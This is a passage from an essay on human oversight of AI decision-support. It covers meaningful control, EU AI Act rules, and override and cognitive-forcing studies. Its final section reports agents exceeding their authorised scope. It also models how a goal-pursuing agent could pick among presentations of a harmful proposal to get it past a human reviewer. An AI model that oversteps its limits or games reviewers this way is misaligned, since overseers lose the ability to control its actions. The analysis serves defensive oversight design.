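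The tracing condition requires that people can trace an outcome to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) explains that this person must understand what the system can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for it. Picking someone to blame afterwards does not satisfy the condition. The safety driver in the fatal Uber crash could have satisfied it only if her training and the design of her job had made it practical for her to take over.

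A system can meet both conditions without anyone approving each output, and approval doesn't guarantee either one. If a hospital has a doctor approve every output, it still fails both when she doesn't understand the software and her approval changes nothing.

Kozlovski argues that both conditions face a problem because reasons often do not single out one action. He uses an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone must choose between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinettist. Perhaps neither career is better, but they aren't exactly equal either. If they were, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would settle the choice, and for many people it wouldn't.

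Such choices also arise in decision support. Suppose a system recommends giving a donated organ to patient A rather than patient B, when there are good reasons for choosing either. Its designers can make it produce an answer by giving each reason a numerical weight, but the weights may create a ranking that the reasons don't support. This makes it unclear what tracking the reasons would mean. Tracing also becomes harder, because the doctor has to answer for the choice, and telling B's family that A is younger doesn't explain why age should count for more than the reasons in B's favour.

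Kozlovski discusses several responses. Designers could make the criterion more precise, but their choice of a precise version would be arbitrary. The system could decline to make a recommendation, but it would be of little use if such cases are common. People could also commit themselves to one option and so create a new reason for choosing it, an idea Kozlovski takes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Kozlovski leaves open whether any of these would work.

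The objection is strongest if tracking requires the system to find the single best action. A more modest version of tracking would require it only to exclude options that the reasons clearly rule out, such as rejecting a patient because of race, and to show when more than one acceptable option remains. A hospital committee could then choose between the remaining options and record its reasons, which would also make clear who was responsible for the choice.

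### Four conditions for an effective overseer

The conditions for meaningful control concern the whole arrangement. By contrast, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask what an individual overseer needs. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an effective overseer must have:

- causal power, meaning that the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects
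- epistemic access, meaning that the person knows enough about the situation to tell when and how to act
- self-control, meaning that the person can decide on an action and carry it through, which exhaustion or a very dull job may prevent
- fitting intentions, meaning that the person wants to reduce the risk and gives proper weight to other people's interests.

On their account, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome, and an effective overseer also needs fitting intentions. This helps explain why a moral crumple zone is unfair, since the person blamed lacked some of the power or knowledge that responsibility requires.

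Gaube and colleagues describe software that reads head scans and gives each a probability of acute bleeding. Suppose it also sorts the scans by that probability, and a radiologist on a night shift has 40 to report at six minutes each. One scan shows a small brain bleed in a woman who has fallen, but the software gives it a low probability and places it 31st.

The radiologist has causal power in principle, because she can open the scans in any order and write whatever report she thinks is right. But if she follows the list, she won't reach this scan for three hours, and her report may come too late. Her epistemic access is also limited. She would probably recognise the bleed if she opened the scan, but she has no indication of which low score is wrong.

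By the 31st scan, tiredness may have weakened the radiologist's self-control. Her intentions may also be divided if the hospital judges her by how quickly she clears the list. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict in recruitment, where a manager has to find the best candidates and also check the software for unfairness. The radiologist may therefore fail to protect this patient even though she has the power to override any output.

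The test is useful because each weakness needs a different remedy. The hospital could guarantee that no emergency scan waits longer than an hour, have someone check a few low-scoring scans early in the shift, shorten the shift, and stop rewarding speed alone. But the four conditions don't establish whether an hour is short enough. Sterz and colleagues leave the required level open because it depends on the setting. They derived the conditions by analysing what oversight is for, so researchers still have to measure how much harm a hospital prevents by meeting them.

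### Oversight beyond the individual case

Gaube and colleagues add that even a good overseer of individual cases can't see everything. They divide oversight into at least three layers: real-time oversight of individual outputs, systemic oversight of how the software performs across many cases, and compliance oversight, which enforces regulations and contracts.

The hospital needs systemic oversight because a single radiologist may see too few bleeds to notice when the software gets worse. Suppose 5 per cent of head scans show a bleed, and the software normally misses one bleed in ten by giving it a low score. After the hospital buys a new scanner, the software misses two in ten. A radiologist who reads 300 scans a month sees about 15 bleeds, so the average number of misses per month rises from 1.5 to 3. But even with the old scanner, she would see three or more misses in almost one month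 in five, so three misses in a month give her little reason to suspect the new one.

A safety officer who collects the results of 1,000 scans a month would normally expect five misses among 50 bleeds. Now there are about ten, and a count that high would occur by chance in only about one month in forty. The officer can suspend the software or ask the supplier to retrain it, which the radiologist usually can't do. This check works only if the hospital eventually learns the correct diagnoses and somebody compares them with the software's scores.

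The framework also covers whether overseers have the right information, notice it, interpret it correctly and can intervene in time. Gaube and colleagues turned these questions into a template and applied it to recruitment, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the recruitment case, it exposed a risk that each of two overseers would leave a problem to the other. These trials show that the template can reveal gaps in a plan, but they did not test whether using it reduces harm.

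### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in recruitment, education and the courts. Under Article 14, providers (the companies that develop the systems or put their names to them) must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

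Providers must enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for decisions
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

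Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 also requires, with some exceptions, that two people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These rules cover causal power and much of epistemic access. Awareness of automation bias is a weaker safeguard, because people can know about a bias and still have it, as the trial with trained physicians in Pakistan suggests. Sterz and colleagues mention the more direct measure of having overseers reach their own judgement before they see the output. Article 14 does not specifically require this, and it does not address conflicts such as a radiologist being responsible for both speed and safety.

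Laux objected that the draft demanded effective oversight but gave little guidance on how to achieve it. The final text has the same weakness, since it lists what overseers must be able to do but sets no minimum share of errors they should catch. A provider can therefore supply a working override button and clear instructions without showing that overseers use them well.

Companies do not yet have to comply with the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than originally planned, to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval under EU law, such as lifts.

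### How people use the power to override

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Green concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies can make faulty algorithms seem acceptable by promising that a person will catch the errors.

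According to Laux, Green would require public bodies to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that their proposed form of oversight works. If no evidence exists, they should run experiments. Laux largely agrees but warns that such tests need an agreed standard of success, which is easier to find for deaths and injuries than for fairness.

How often people override a system is weak evidence of whether they should. In a yes-or-no decision, overriding either corrects an error or creates one, so overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right. If an algorithm is wrong in 10 of 100 cases, a judge who overrides 10 of the 100 at random will, on average, correct one error and introduce nine.

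Judges use this power often, as they did in the Utah trial. In a 2023 working paper, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that 90 per cent of bail judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, and that most did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less strongly to striking events.

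A court that abolished overrides would therefore lose the good ones along with the bad. It might do better to give judges feedback on their overrides, or to find out what the best judges notice, but both require it to keep records of overrides and their outcomes.

An override can also look like an error because the judge has a different aim. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied judges in Virginia who saw a score for each defendant's risk of reoffending at sentencing. The judges systematically gave young defendants lighter sentences, although young people are more likely to reoffend. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. These decisions are mistakes if the only aim is to prevent reoffending, but on the tracking view the judges may have been responding to a reason that the score left out.

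The evidence from child protection is more favourable to human oversight. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about suspected abuse or neglect see a risk score from 1 to 20 and decide whether to investigate. A technical fault caused the software to display some wrong scores. In a 2020 paper, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared the scores staff had seen with the scores the software should have displayed. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

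The staff did not know about the fault, but they could compare the score with other evidence, including the caller's account and the family's records. A radiologist who has not yet opened a scan cannot make such a comparison.

A team led by Hao-Fei Cheng then analysed four years of decisions in the same county. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, the share of reports investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With staff making the decisions, the gap was 9 points. The Associated Press reported in 2022 that staff had disagreed with the score about a third of the time. Interviews suggested that staff looked at each family's situation as a whole and adjusted for what they saw as the algorithm's limits. The smaller gap does not show that each decision was right, and the effect of the overrides on accuracy was less clear.

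### The case for control

Green's criticism applies most strongly to policies that rely on a person to catch every error. A better defence of control is that others can check parts of it. A hospital can record which recommendations a radiologist saw, which she changed and what happened to the patients. An inspector can test whether the stop button works and how long it takes. It is much harder to tell from the hospital's records whether a score made the radiologist overlook something.

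Human control can also make clear who has to answer for a decision. Koulu notes that some lawyers want it because liability law needs someone to hold responsible. Others connect it with democratic legitimacy. The philosopher John Danaher, for example, argues that people must be able to understand and take part in the procedures that govern them. Koulu calls the focus on human control in policy "insufficient and misguided", because policymakers have neglected research on its limits. That research gives policymakers a reason to demand more than a person's signature, but it does not show that they should remove the person.

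Even imperfect control can prevent a lot of harm. An overseer who stops half of a system's harmful errors halves the harm, if she introduces no new errors and the system stays the same. But if a hospital uses her presence to justify buying software that makes three times as many harmful errors, and she still stops half of them, the result is 50 per cent more harm than the original software would have caused without her. To know whether an overseer makes patients safer, the hospital has to consider what software it would have bought without one.

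People can sometimes use control to undo harm after oversight has failed. In 2020, after school exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to adjust grades. The EDPS points out that Ofqual's external advisers had no power to change the algorithm. About 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. After days of protests, the government and Ofqual abandoned the results and let students use their teachers' grades. By then, some students had lost their university places, but many others got theirs back.

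## Oversight as shaping the system's influence on the person

A person who can override a system still has to decide when to, and the system has often already influenced their judgement. Mediation-based oversight tries to manage that influence. Much of its philosophical basis comes from Verbeek, who thinks the usual way of judging technology rests on a mistake.

### Accompanying technology

Verbeek argues that nobody can judge a technology from outside, because technologies help to shape what people perceive and do, including their moral decisions. The standards people use to judge a technology come from lives that technology has already shaped. He compares the traditional ethicist to a border guard who inspects each new technology and decides whether to admit it into human life, a role that wrongly assumes people and technology are on opposite sides of a border. He suggests that being "against"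 technology makes as little sense as being against gravity or language.

He takes an alternative from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who treated criticism as work at the limits of one's own situation. People can't step outside every influence, but they can ask where a particular one comes from, what it does and whether it could be different. On this view, ethicists should "accompany" technology, a term from the Belgian philosopher Gilbert Hottois, by taking part in its design, introduction and use.

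Verbeek's argument works well against the idea of a judge whom no technology has influenced, but it doesn't show that nobody can be free of a particular system's influence. A doctor who hasn't yet seen the risk score relies on her training, a thermometer and blood tests, which are all technological, but her view is still independent of the score. Comparing her judgments with those of colleagues who have seen it can reveal the score's effect. Unlike gravity, a program can also be avoided, since a hospital can decline to buy it, and Verbeek accepts that people may still reject a technology. His argument is a good reason to study influence closely, but not a reason to give up the power to override a system or switch it off.

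He also distinguishes governing technology from steering it. People who try to steer technology assume they can direct it from outside. Those who govern it accept that it has dynamics of its own and that they are never fully independent of it, so they shape their involvement with it as they go. A hospital that governed its risk score would expect the score to change what doctors check and how they talk about patients, and would watch for such changes, whereas one that tried to steer might declare the score "advisory" and consider the matter settled.

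Verbeek gives designers three tasks. They should anticipate influences, using his scheme of where and how a technology acts on people. They should then assess those influences by asking four questions:

- What speaks for and against the influence they intend?
- What unintended influences can they foresee?
- Is the form acceptable, given how strong and how visible it is?
- What will it do to individuals and to shared practices? Speed bumps, for example, slow down cars but may also attract skateboarders.

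Finally, they should design desirable influences into the technology.

Verbeek's main example is a Dutch system for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), who have to exercise enough to slow the disease without overexerting themselves. Sensors track a patient's activity and condition, and a website recommends exercise. A conventional review would assess whether the system is safe, reliable and not too invasive. Verbeek also asks how it affects daily life. Patients might start to see everything they do as a medical matter. They would gain independence but also take on more responsibility if something went wrong, and nurses might spend less time talking to them. Designers could respond by limiting patients to two checks a day and requiring regular visits to a nurse or doctor. Verbeek did not test these ideas. The limit could be dangerous for someone whose breathing gets worse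 after the second check, so designers would have to find out how it affects patients.

### Mapping influence step by step

A hospital could apply this approach in five steps: map the influences, decide which are acceptable and to whom, change the design, observe how people use it, and revise.

Staff could map the deterioration score's influences by following one decision from the patient's data to the outcome. At each point, they would ask what people see, what they don't see and what burdens they would face for disagreeing. The map should include people who never use the software, because they may bear most of the consequences.

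Those people may also disagree about what is acceptable. A tired night doctor may welcome a list that omits low-scoring patients, but an omitted patient would probably object. So the hospital has to ask both the doctor and the patient, or someone who can speak for the patient. It may decide to keep some influences, such as showing very high scores in red. The table lists three it might want to change.

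| Influence | Who may lose by it | Change to the design | Sign that the change isn't working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors see the score before they examine the patient | Patients whose condition the score misjudges | Show the score after the doctor enters an estimate | Doctors enter the same estimate for almost everyone |
| Patients who score below 20 don't appear on the night list | Low-scoring patients who are getting worse | Add a few of them at random each night | Doctors skip the added patients |
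| Doctors have to justify overriding the score but not following it | Doctors, and patients for whom the score is wrong | Ask for reasons in a random tenth of all decisions | Doctors paste in stock phrases |

Observing how people use a design is important because they may not use it as its makers expect. In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many still tried to check every answer, and found this frustrating and ineffective. They were happier when they focused on borderline grades or on the kinds of answer the AI tended to misjudge. They also wanted a clear role, some insight into how the AI decided, and contact with other overseers. The workshops were small and explored what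 overseers want, so they can't show whether meeting these wishes would help people catch more errors.

The software may not behave as its makers expect either. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026) examined a chatbot that helped people reflect on their careers. Its designers had given it written instructions not to flatter users and to challenge them gently. The researchers classified all 17,930 conversation turns using language models that they had checked against human coders. The chatbot praised users in half of its turns and almost never challenged them, although it followed rules that were easy to check, such as a limit on reply length. A designer's instructions are therefore poor evidence of a system's influence. Nepal and colleagues recommend writing rules that people can check against transcripts, and then checking them.

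To make sure it follows through on revision, the hospital could decide in advance what result would make it reverse a change. For example, if most doctors are entering the same estimate for every patient three months after the change, the extra step is wasting their time and the hospital should drop or redesign it.

### Judging before seeing the advice

Asking for an estimate first is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people stop and think before they can continue. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists and planned pauses. It had a mixed record even before designers applied it to AI. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (2019) describes a tool that seemed to improve doctors' reasoning when they thought aloud in interviews. A randomised trial did not confirm the benefit, possibly because participants didn't engage with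 the tool when nobody was watching.

In the best-known test with AI, published in 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to choose ingredient swaps that would reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. As a group, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing a suggestion and an explanation straight away. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

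In a 2022 study of 19 veterinary radiologists, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested the effect of recording a provisional finding before seeing the AI's. Radiologists who did this were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, so they became more independent of it but no better at telling its good advice from its bad advice. They also found the AI less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. The extra step did not lengthen the task.

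*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) reports more encouraging figures from simulated medical emergencies. In one version, the AI's recommendation appeared only at the end of a spoken description of the case, so many participants had already answered. When the recommendation was wrong, participants kept a correct early answer in 29 cases and switched to a wrong one in two. In another 12 cases, they first answered after seeing the wrong recommendation, and only half of those answers were correct. Participants who answered early still used good advice, correcting a wrong answer in 15 cases after a correct recommendation. But participants chose when to answer, and those who answered early may simply have been more confident or better informed.

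Cognitive forcing has done less well in more complicated tasks. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before giving their verdict, some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither.

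According to the paper's abstract, the questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most. The people who answered them did miss the fewest errors, but the difference was statistically significant only in comparison with the "what if" group, not with the people who answered no questions. When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the odds of a correct verdict were 55 per cent lower with the assumption questions than with no questions. Because the unadjusted and adjusted results point in opposite directions, the experiment gives designers little reason to adopt either type of question. The questions did not make the work feel significantly more demanding. Participants' satisfaction was a poor guide to the questions' value, because they found the "what if" questions more helpful even though the group that answered those missed the most errors.

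A warning alone may protect people from a manipulative chatbot better than a warning they must answer in writing. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) tested a browser tool that monitors a chatbot and uses an animated dog to alert the user to manipulative behaviour, such as flattery or favouring a brand. They randomly assigned 150 people to five groups, who planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them. Without the tool, people followed 71.7 per cent of the steered recommendations. With a warning at the moment of manipulation, they followed 53.7 per cent. When they also had to write a response to the warning, they followed 63.0 per cent, which did not differ reliably from either the warning alone or no tool. Briefing people about manipulation beforehand had no significant effect.

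With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from forcing. It also doesn't show whether the warnings made people distrust good recommendations. Still, the result is consistent with an earlier experiment that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite. In that experiment, AI recommendations biased 373 people's judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and none of three types of forcing reduced the bias. Forcing has worked in some short tasks with one clear answer, but there is little evidence that it works for long plans or conversations.

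### Evidence without a recommendation

A designer can also remove the recommendation. In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI", which shows evidence for and against each option and leaves the conclusion to the user. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts this with the usual approach of "recommend and defend", in which the system gives an answer and then justifies it. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) describes a more confrontational variant, in which the AI presents only the evidence against the option the user prefers.

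To test Miller's idea, we need to look at more than accuracy, because two people can be equally accurate and make opposite errors. Suppose that 50 of 100 patients will deteriorate. One doctor correctly flags 35 of them and wrongly flags 5 of the others. Another flags 45 of them and 15 of the others. Both are right 80 times, but the first misses more patients and the second raises more false alarms. Signal detection theory separates their ability from their threshold:

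ability: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

threshold: *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

*H* is the share of real cases that the person flags, *F* is the share of other cases that they flag wrongly, and *z* converts a share into units of standard deviation. Both doctors have a *d′* of 1.8. The first has a threshold of 0.38, so she needs more evidence to flag a patient than the second, who has a threshold of −0.38.

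In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) applied these measures to 290 people who judged whether a given theme linked some of the words in a set of 16. The AI was right 70 per cent of the time. Compared with working alone, seeing a recommendation lowered people's threshold by 0.19, and seeing a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Seeing evidence without a recommendation lowered it by 0.09, which could have been chance. People's overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Decisions took an average of 48.5 seconds with evidence alone and 28.9 seconds with a plain recommendation. Over 100 decisions, that difference would add up to about 33 minutes.

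Benk and Miller call the lower threshold a "hidden bias". Evidence on its own may avoid some of it, but 0.09 is about halfway between no change and the effect of a recommendation, so the designs differ less sharply than the label suggests. A lower threshold isn't always worse. People without AI were cautious about saying a theme was present, and if doctors are too cautious about flagging patients, a lower threshold could save lives. In a criminal investigation, it could lead to more false accusations. Designers therefore have to decide which errors matter more before they can tell whether the slower design is worth the time.

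### Reflection machines

In *Reflection Machines*, Haselager, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2023) propose keeping the recommendation and adding a second system that challenges the doctor's decision with questions. This "reflection machine" receives the patient's data, the recommendation, and possibly a record of how the doctor usually decides. Its questions cover the weakest evidence for the planned decision, the strongest evidence for the alternative, and missing evidence that could change the result.

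They illustrate the idea with a 40-year-old man who has had severe back pain for more than a year. A Dutch decision-support tool estimated his chance of benefiting from surgery at 28 per cent, and the surgeon sent him to a programme of physical and psychological treatment. His pain persisted, and a physiotherapist there suspected spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the space around the nerves. A scan confirmed it, and three months after an operation his symptoms had gone.

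A reflection machine might have pointed out that the patient's pain spread to his legs when he walked and went away when he rested, which fits stenosis, and asked why nobody had ordered a scan. But nobody had yet built such a machine for this purpose when Haselager and colleagues described it, and they chose a case in which the first decision was wrong. The same questions about other patients could lead to unnecessary scans or operations, so a trial would have to count those as well as the corrected errors.

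Asking a person questions has an advantage, in theory, over asking them for a first judgement. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, point out that a person who judges first still has to reconcile their own reasoning with the AI's separate analysis. Evaluative AI also usually gathers the evidence without the person, whereas a reflection machine can start from the person's own reasoning. Their position paper presents no new data, and they accept that more automation may be better when little is at stake or time is short.

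Questions also influence people. The career chatbot that Nepal and colleagues audited was tested in a randomised trial against a written form with nearly the same questions. After four days, chatbot users were slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful than those who had filled in the form (standardised differences of 0.04 to 0.07). A month later, they were exploring a wider range of careers. This could be welcome for someone who had settled too early, but the programme was also meant to help people commit.

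The conversations suggest that repeated questioning is the explanation. The form asked people to decide once, whereas the chatbot asked again if they hesitated, and the people it pressed most ended up with the most doubts. This is only a correlation, and people who were already doubtful may have hesitated more and so been pressed more. It is still a good reason for a reflection machine to accept "I have considered that" as an answer.

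### What the EU prohibits

Some influences are harmful enough for lawmakers to ban. Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, under certain conditions. To apply the ban to a chatbot that hides the likely costs of a court case from tenants, an authority would have to establish that:

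- the chatbot used such a technique
- the aim or effect was to distort tenants' behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision
- tenants therefore made a decision they would not otherwise have made
- this caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to.

The authority does not have to prove that the company meant to harm anyone. Although the ban uses the word "purposefully", the European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 say that the ban can cover a system that learned manipulative techniques by itself during training, for instance by exploiting human feedback.

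The effect on the decision is probably the hardest part to prove. Suppose that 30 in every 100 tennants go to court after using the chatbot, compared with 20 in every 100 who use an honest version. About a third of those 30 went because of the missing information, but nobody can tell which ones. The ban covers distorting the behaviour of groups as well as individuals, so a comparison like this could be more useful than any one tenant's testimony. The company is usually in the best position to make the comparison.

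Article 5 also prohibits systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or their social or economic situation, again only if they distort behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Companies that break either rule risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Most of the ways decision-support systems influence people fall outside both rules. For example, a hospital that leaves low-scoring patients off a list may endanger them without manipulating anyone.

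The EU's Digital Services Act sets a lower threshold for prohibiting manipulation by online platforms such as marketplaces and social networks. They may not design their interfaces to deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair free and informed decisions, even if no significant harm follows. Labelling an influence may not neutralise it. In a shopping experiment that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, fewer than one in four people noticed that a chatbot was steering them towards sponsored products, and a "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the effect.

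### A standard for good influence

Critics object that knowing how a technology influences people isn't enough to determine which influences are good. The philosopher Martin Heidegger criticized modern technology as a whole for making people see the world as a stock of resources. Ihde and Verbeek set aside such general claims to study particular devices. *Beyond the means?* (2025) argues that this undermined their own aim of saying something about how technology ought to be.

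A defender can reply that the standards may come from elsewhere. Medical ethics already requires doctors to respect a patient's wishes, and mapping a score's influence can reveal that doctors have stopped asking about those wishes. This reply is weaker when a system changes the standard, as the news app did when it changed what its reader enjoyed. A hospital can reduce this problem by writing down what it expects of good care before it installs the software. Staff may later have good reasons to revise those expectations, but they will at least notice when they do.

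### Power and ownership

Critics also say that mediation theory concentrates on one person and one device and overlooks who owns the device. Longo and Kudina (2026), in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, discuss several of these critics, including David Kaplan, who warned that the approach risks being "naïve to power". For example, a map of how a score affects doctors might omit that only the supplier can change the alarm threshold.

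Verbeek has responded by using Foucault to treat power as part of mediation. Longo and Kudina reply that even private use of technology is collective. They discuss people who ask ChatGPT to describe them, correct the flattering result and compare it online with the results other people got. They argue that people can understand and contest an algorithm without seeing its code, much as ride-hailing drivers have learned to exploit surge pricing.

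These examples show that users aren't passive, but they don't show that users have much power. A driver who exploits surge pricing still can't set the company's commission. The criticism is partly right, and a map of influences should also record who gains from each influence and who can change it. If only the supplier can change the threshold, the hospital needs a contract or a regulator to give it control.

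### Who steers the user

Finally, designers who deliberately shape a system's influence are themselves steering people. In 1995, the Dutch philosopher Hans Achterhuis proposed giving some moral tasks to devices, so that people wouldn't have to think about the environment every time they took a shower. Critics feared that this would threaten people's freedom. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein later tried to protect that freedom by requiring that people can always ignore a "nudge", such as placing salads at the front of a canteen.

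Verbeek finds this inadequate because it relies on the idea of a person who stands apart from all influence and accepts or rejects each nudge. He argues that designers influence people whatever they do, so the wrong is in refusing to take responsibility for that influence. He also thinks users should learn to recognise how technologies influence them.

Influence is unavoidable, but that doesn't give designers the right to choose its direction. A canteen has to put some food at the front, but the people who eat there can still expect a say in which food it is. Designers also can't count on users to recognise an influence. In the experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, 80 per cent of participants never flagged a manipulative message. The warnings that reduced compliance did not make people significantly more aware of manipulation, so they protected people partly by steering them too.

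Designs meant to protect users need the same scrutiny as the systems they correct. A hospital that makes doctors enter their own estimate before they see the system's score should tell them why, check whether patients benefit, and remove the step if they don't.

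## How the two kinds of oversight fare when the system pursues its own goals

A system pursues its own goals when we can best predict its behaviour by assuming that it works towards an outcome its user did not choose. Suppose training has led the programmer's AI agent to try to finish as many tasks as possible, while the programmer wants a database that still works tomorrow. The same actions usually serve both goals, but the goals conflict when deleting a table is the quickest way to finish a task.

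Saying that a system pursues its own goals doesn't imply that it is conscious. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the "intentional stance", which means predicting something's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with goals. This is unnecessary for a hammer, which can't respond to its surroundings, but it is often the most useful way to understand AI systems, which can learn from theirs and find solutions that surprise their designers. The paper leaves open whether such a system really has goals or a mind.

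In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, which evaluates AI models, all reported that AI agents had exceeded their authorised scope during tests. An overseer therefore can't assume that an agent will stay within its limits. The reports alone don't show that the agents had goals of their own, since an agent may also misread a limit or be given a poorly defined one.

### What each approach assumes

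Control-based oversight assumes that the overseer's judgement is independent of the system. If the system selects what she sees, she may still have all the power that Sterz and colleagues say an overseer needs, but not the knowledge. Mediation-based oversight assumes that the system's influence stays stable long enough to be mapped. If a hospital finds that doctors follow risk scores too readily when they are printed in red, it can print them in black, and the scoring system will not adapt to the change. A system pursuing its own goals might find another way to get the doctors' agreement.

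Both assumptions fail when a system changes its behaviour according to what its overseer approves. Her past decisions then affect what she sees next, so her judgement is no longer independent. The system's influence also changes whenever the hospital corrects it, so the map goes out of date. This can happen without anyone intending it. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' approval learned to treat susceptible users differently from others.

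### Choosing how to present a proposal

A simple model shows how much difference adaptation can make. An agent proposes a harmful change to a database, and a reviewer decides whether to allow it. In tests, she has wrongly approved 5 per cent of harmful proposals, each of which she saw in one presentation. But the agent can present this proposal in 20 ways and can predict exactly how she would respond to each. It fails only if she would reject all 20. If *p* is her error rate for any one presentation and *n* is the number of presentations, then:

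chance that the proposal passes = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Reviewer's error rate | 20 presentations | 2 presentations |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 10% |
| 1% | 18% | 2% |

The reviewer is as careful as she was in the tests. Her approval rate rises from 5 to 64 per cent because the agent chooses from 20 presentations and shows her only one that she would approve, if there is one. This selection won't be visible in the record of her decisions, since she never sees the other 19. If the agent submitted the same proposal repeatedly instead, the record would at least include her rejections.

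Reducing the reviewer's errors strengthens control. Limiting the presentations, for example with a fixed format, is a way of designing the system's influence. Each greatly reduces the risk, but only the combination brings it below the 5 per cent that the tests suggested. With all 20 presentations still available, the reviewer would have to miss only about one harmful proposal in 390 to bring the risk down to 5 per cent. Two reviewers who must both approve would miss one in 400 if each had a 5 per cent error rate and their errors were unrelated.

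In the model, correcting influences one by one also helps little. If the hospital or company finds and forbids one misleading presentation, the agent still has 19 left, and the chance of passing falls only from 64 to 62 per cent. Permitting only a few formats therefore protects the reviewer much better than banning misleading ones as they are discovered.

### When the model's assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that the reviewer's responses to the 20 presentations are independent, which they often won't be. If she ignores the agent's description and checks the command itself, her decision won't depend on how the agent words the proposal, and the chance that a harmful proposal passes stays at 5 per cent. In an intermediate case, she might recognise nine in ten harmful proposals however they are presented, but have a 50 per cent chance of approving each presentation of the rest. Her average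 error rate is still 5 per cent, but with 20 presentations the chance of passing rises to about 10 per cent. A test that shows each proposal only once can't distinguish these cases.

The agent's predictions may also be wrong. If it chose a presentation at random, its chance of success would fall back to 5 per cent. If it recognised 80 per cent of the presentations that would succeed, but also expected success from 10 per cent of those that would fail, its chance would be about 28 per cent. Even fairly poor predictions could therefore make the reviewer much less reliable than she seemed in testing.

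But 20 presentations may be far too few for a system that writes freely. With 100 independent presentations, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one would get a harmful proposal past a reviewer with a 1 per cent error rate.

A short fixed format may leave out something the reviewer needs. If that raised her error rate from 5 to 8 per cent, a harmful proposal with two possible presentations would have a 15 per cent chance of passing. That is worse than the 10 per cent chance at the lower error rate, but still much better than the 64 per cent chance with 20 presentations. A fixed format also limits only how the agent describes a proposal, not which proposals it can make. An agent that could reach its goal through any of ten harmful proposals, each with two presentations, would again have 20 chances.

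### The off-switch game

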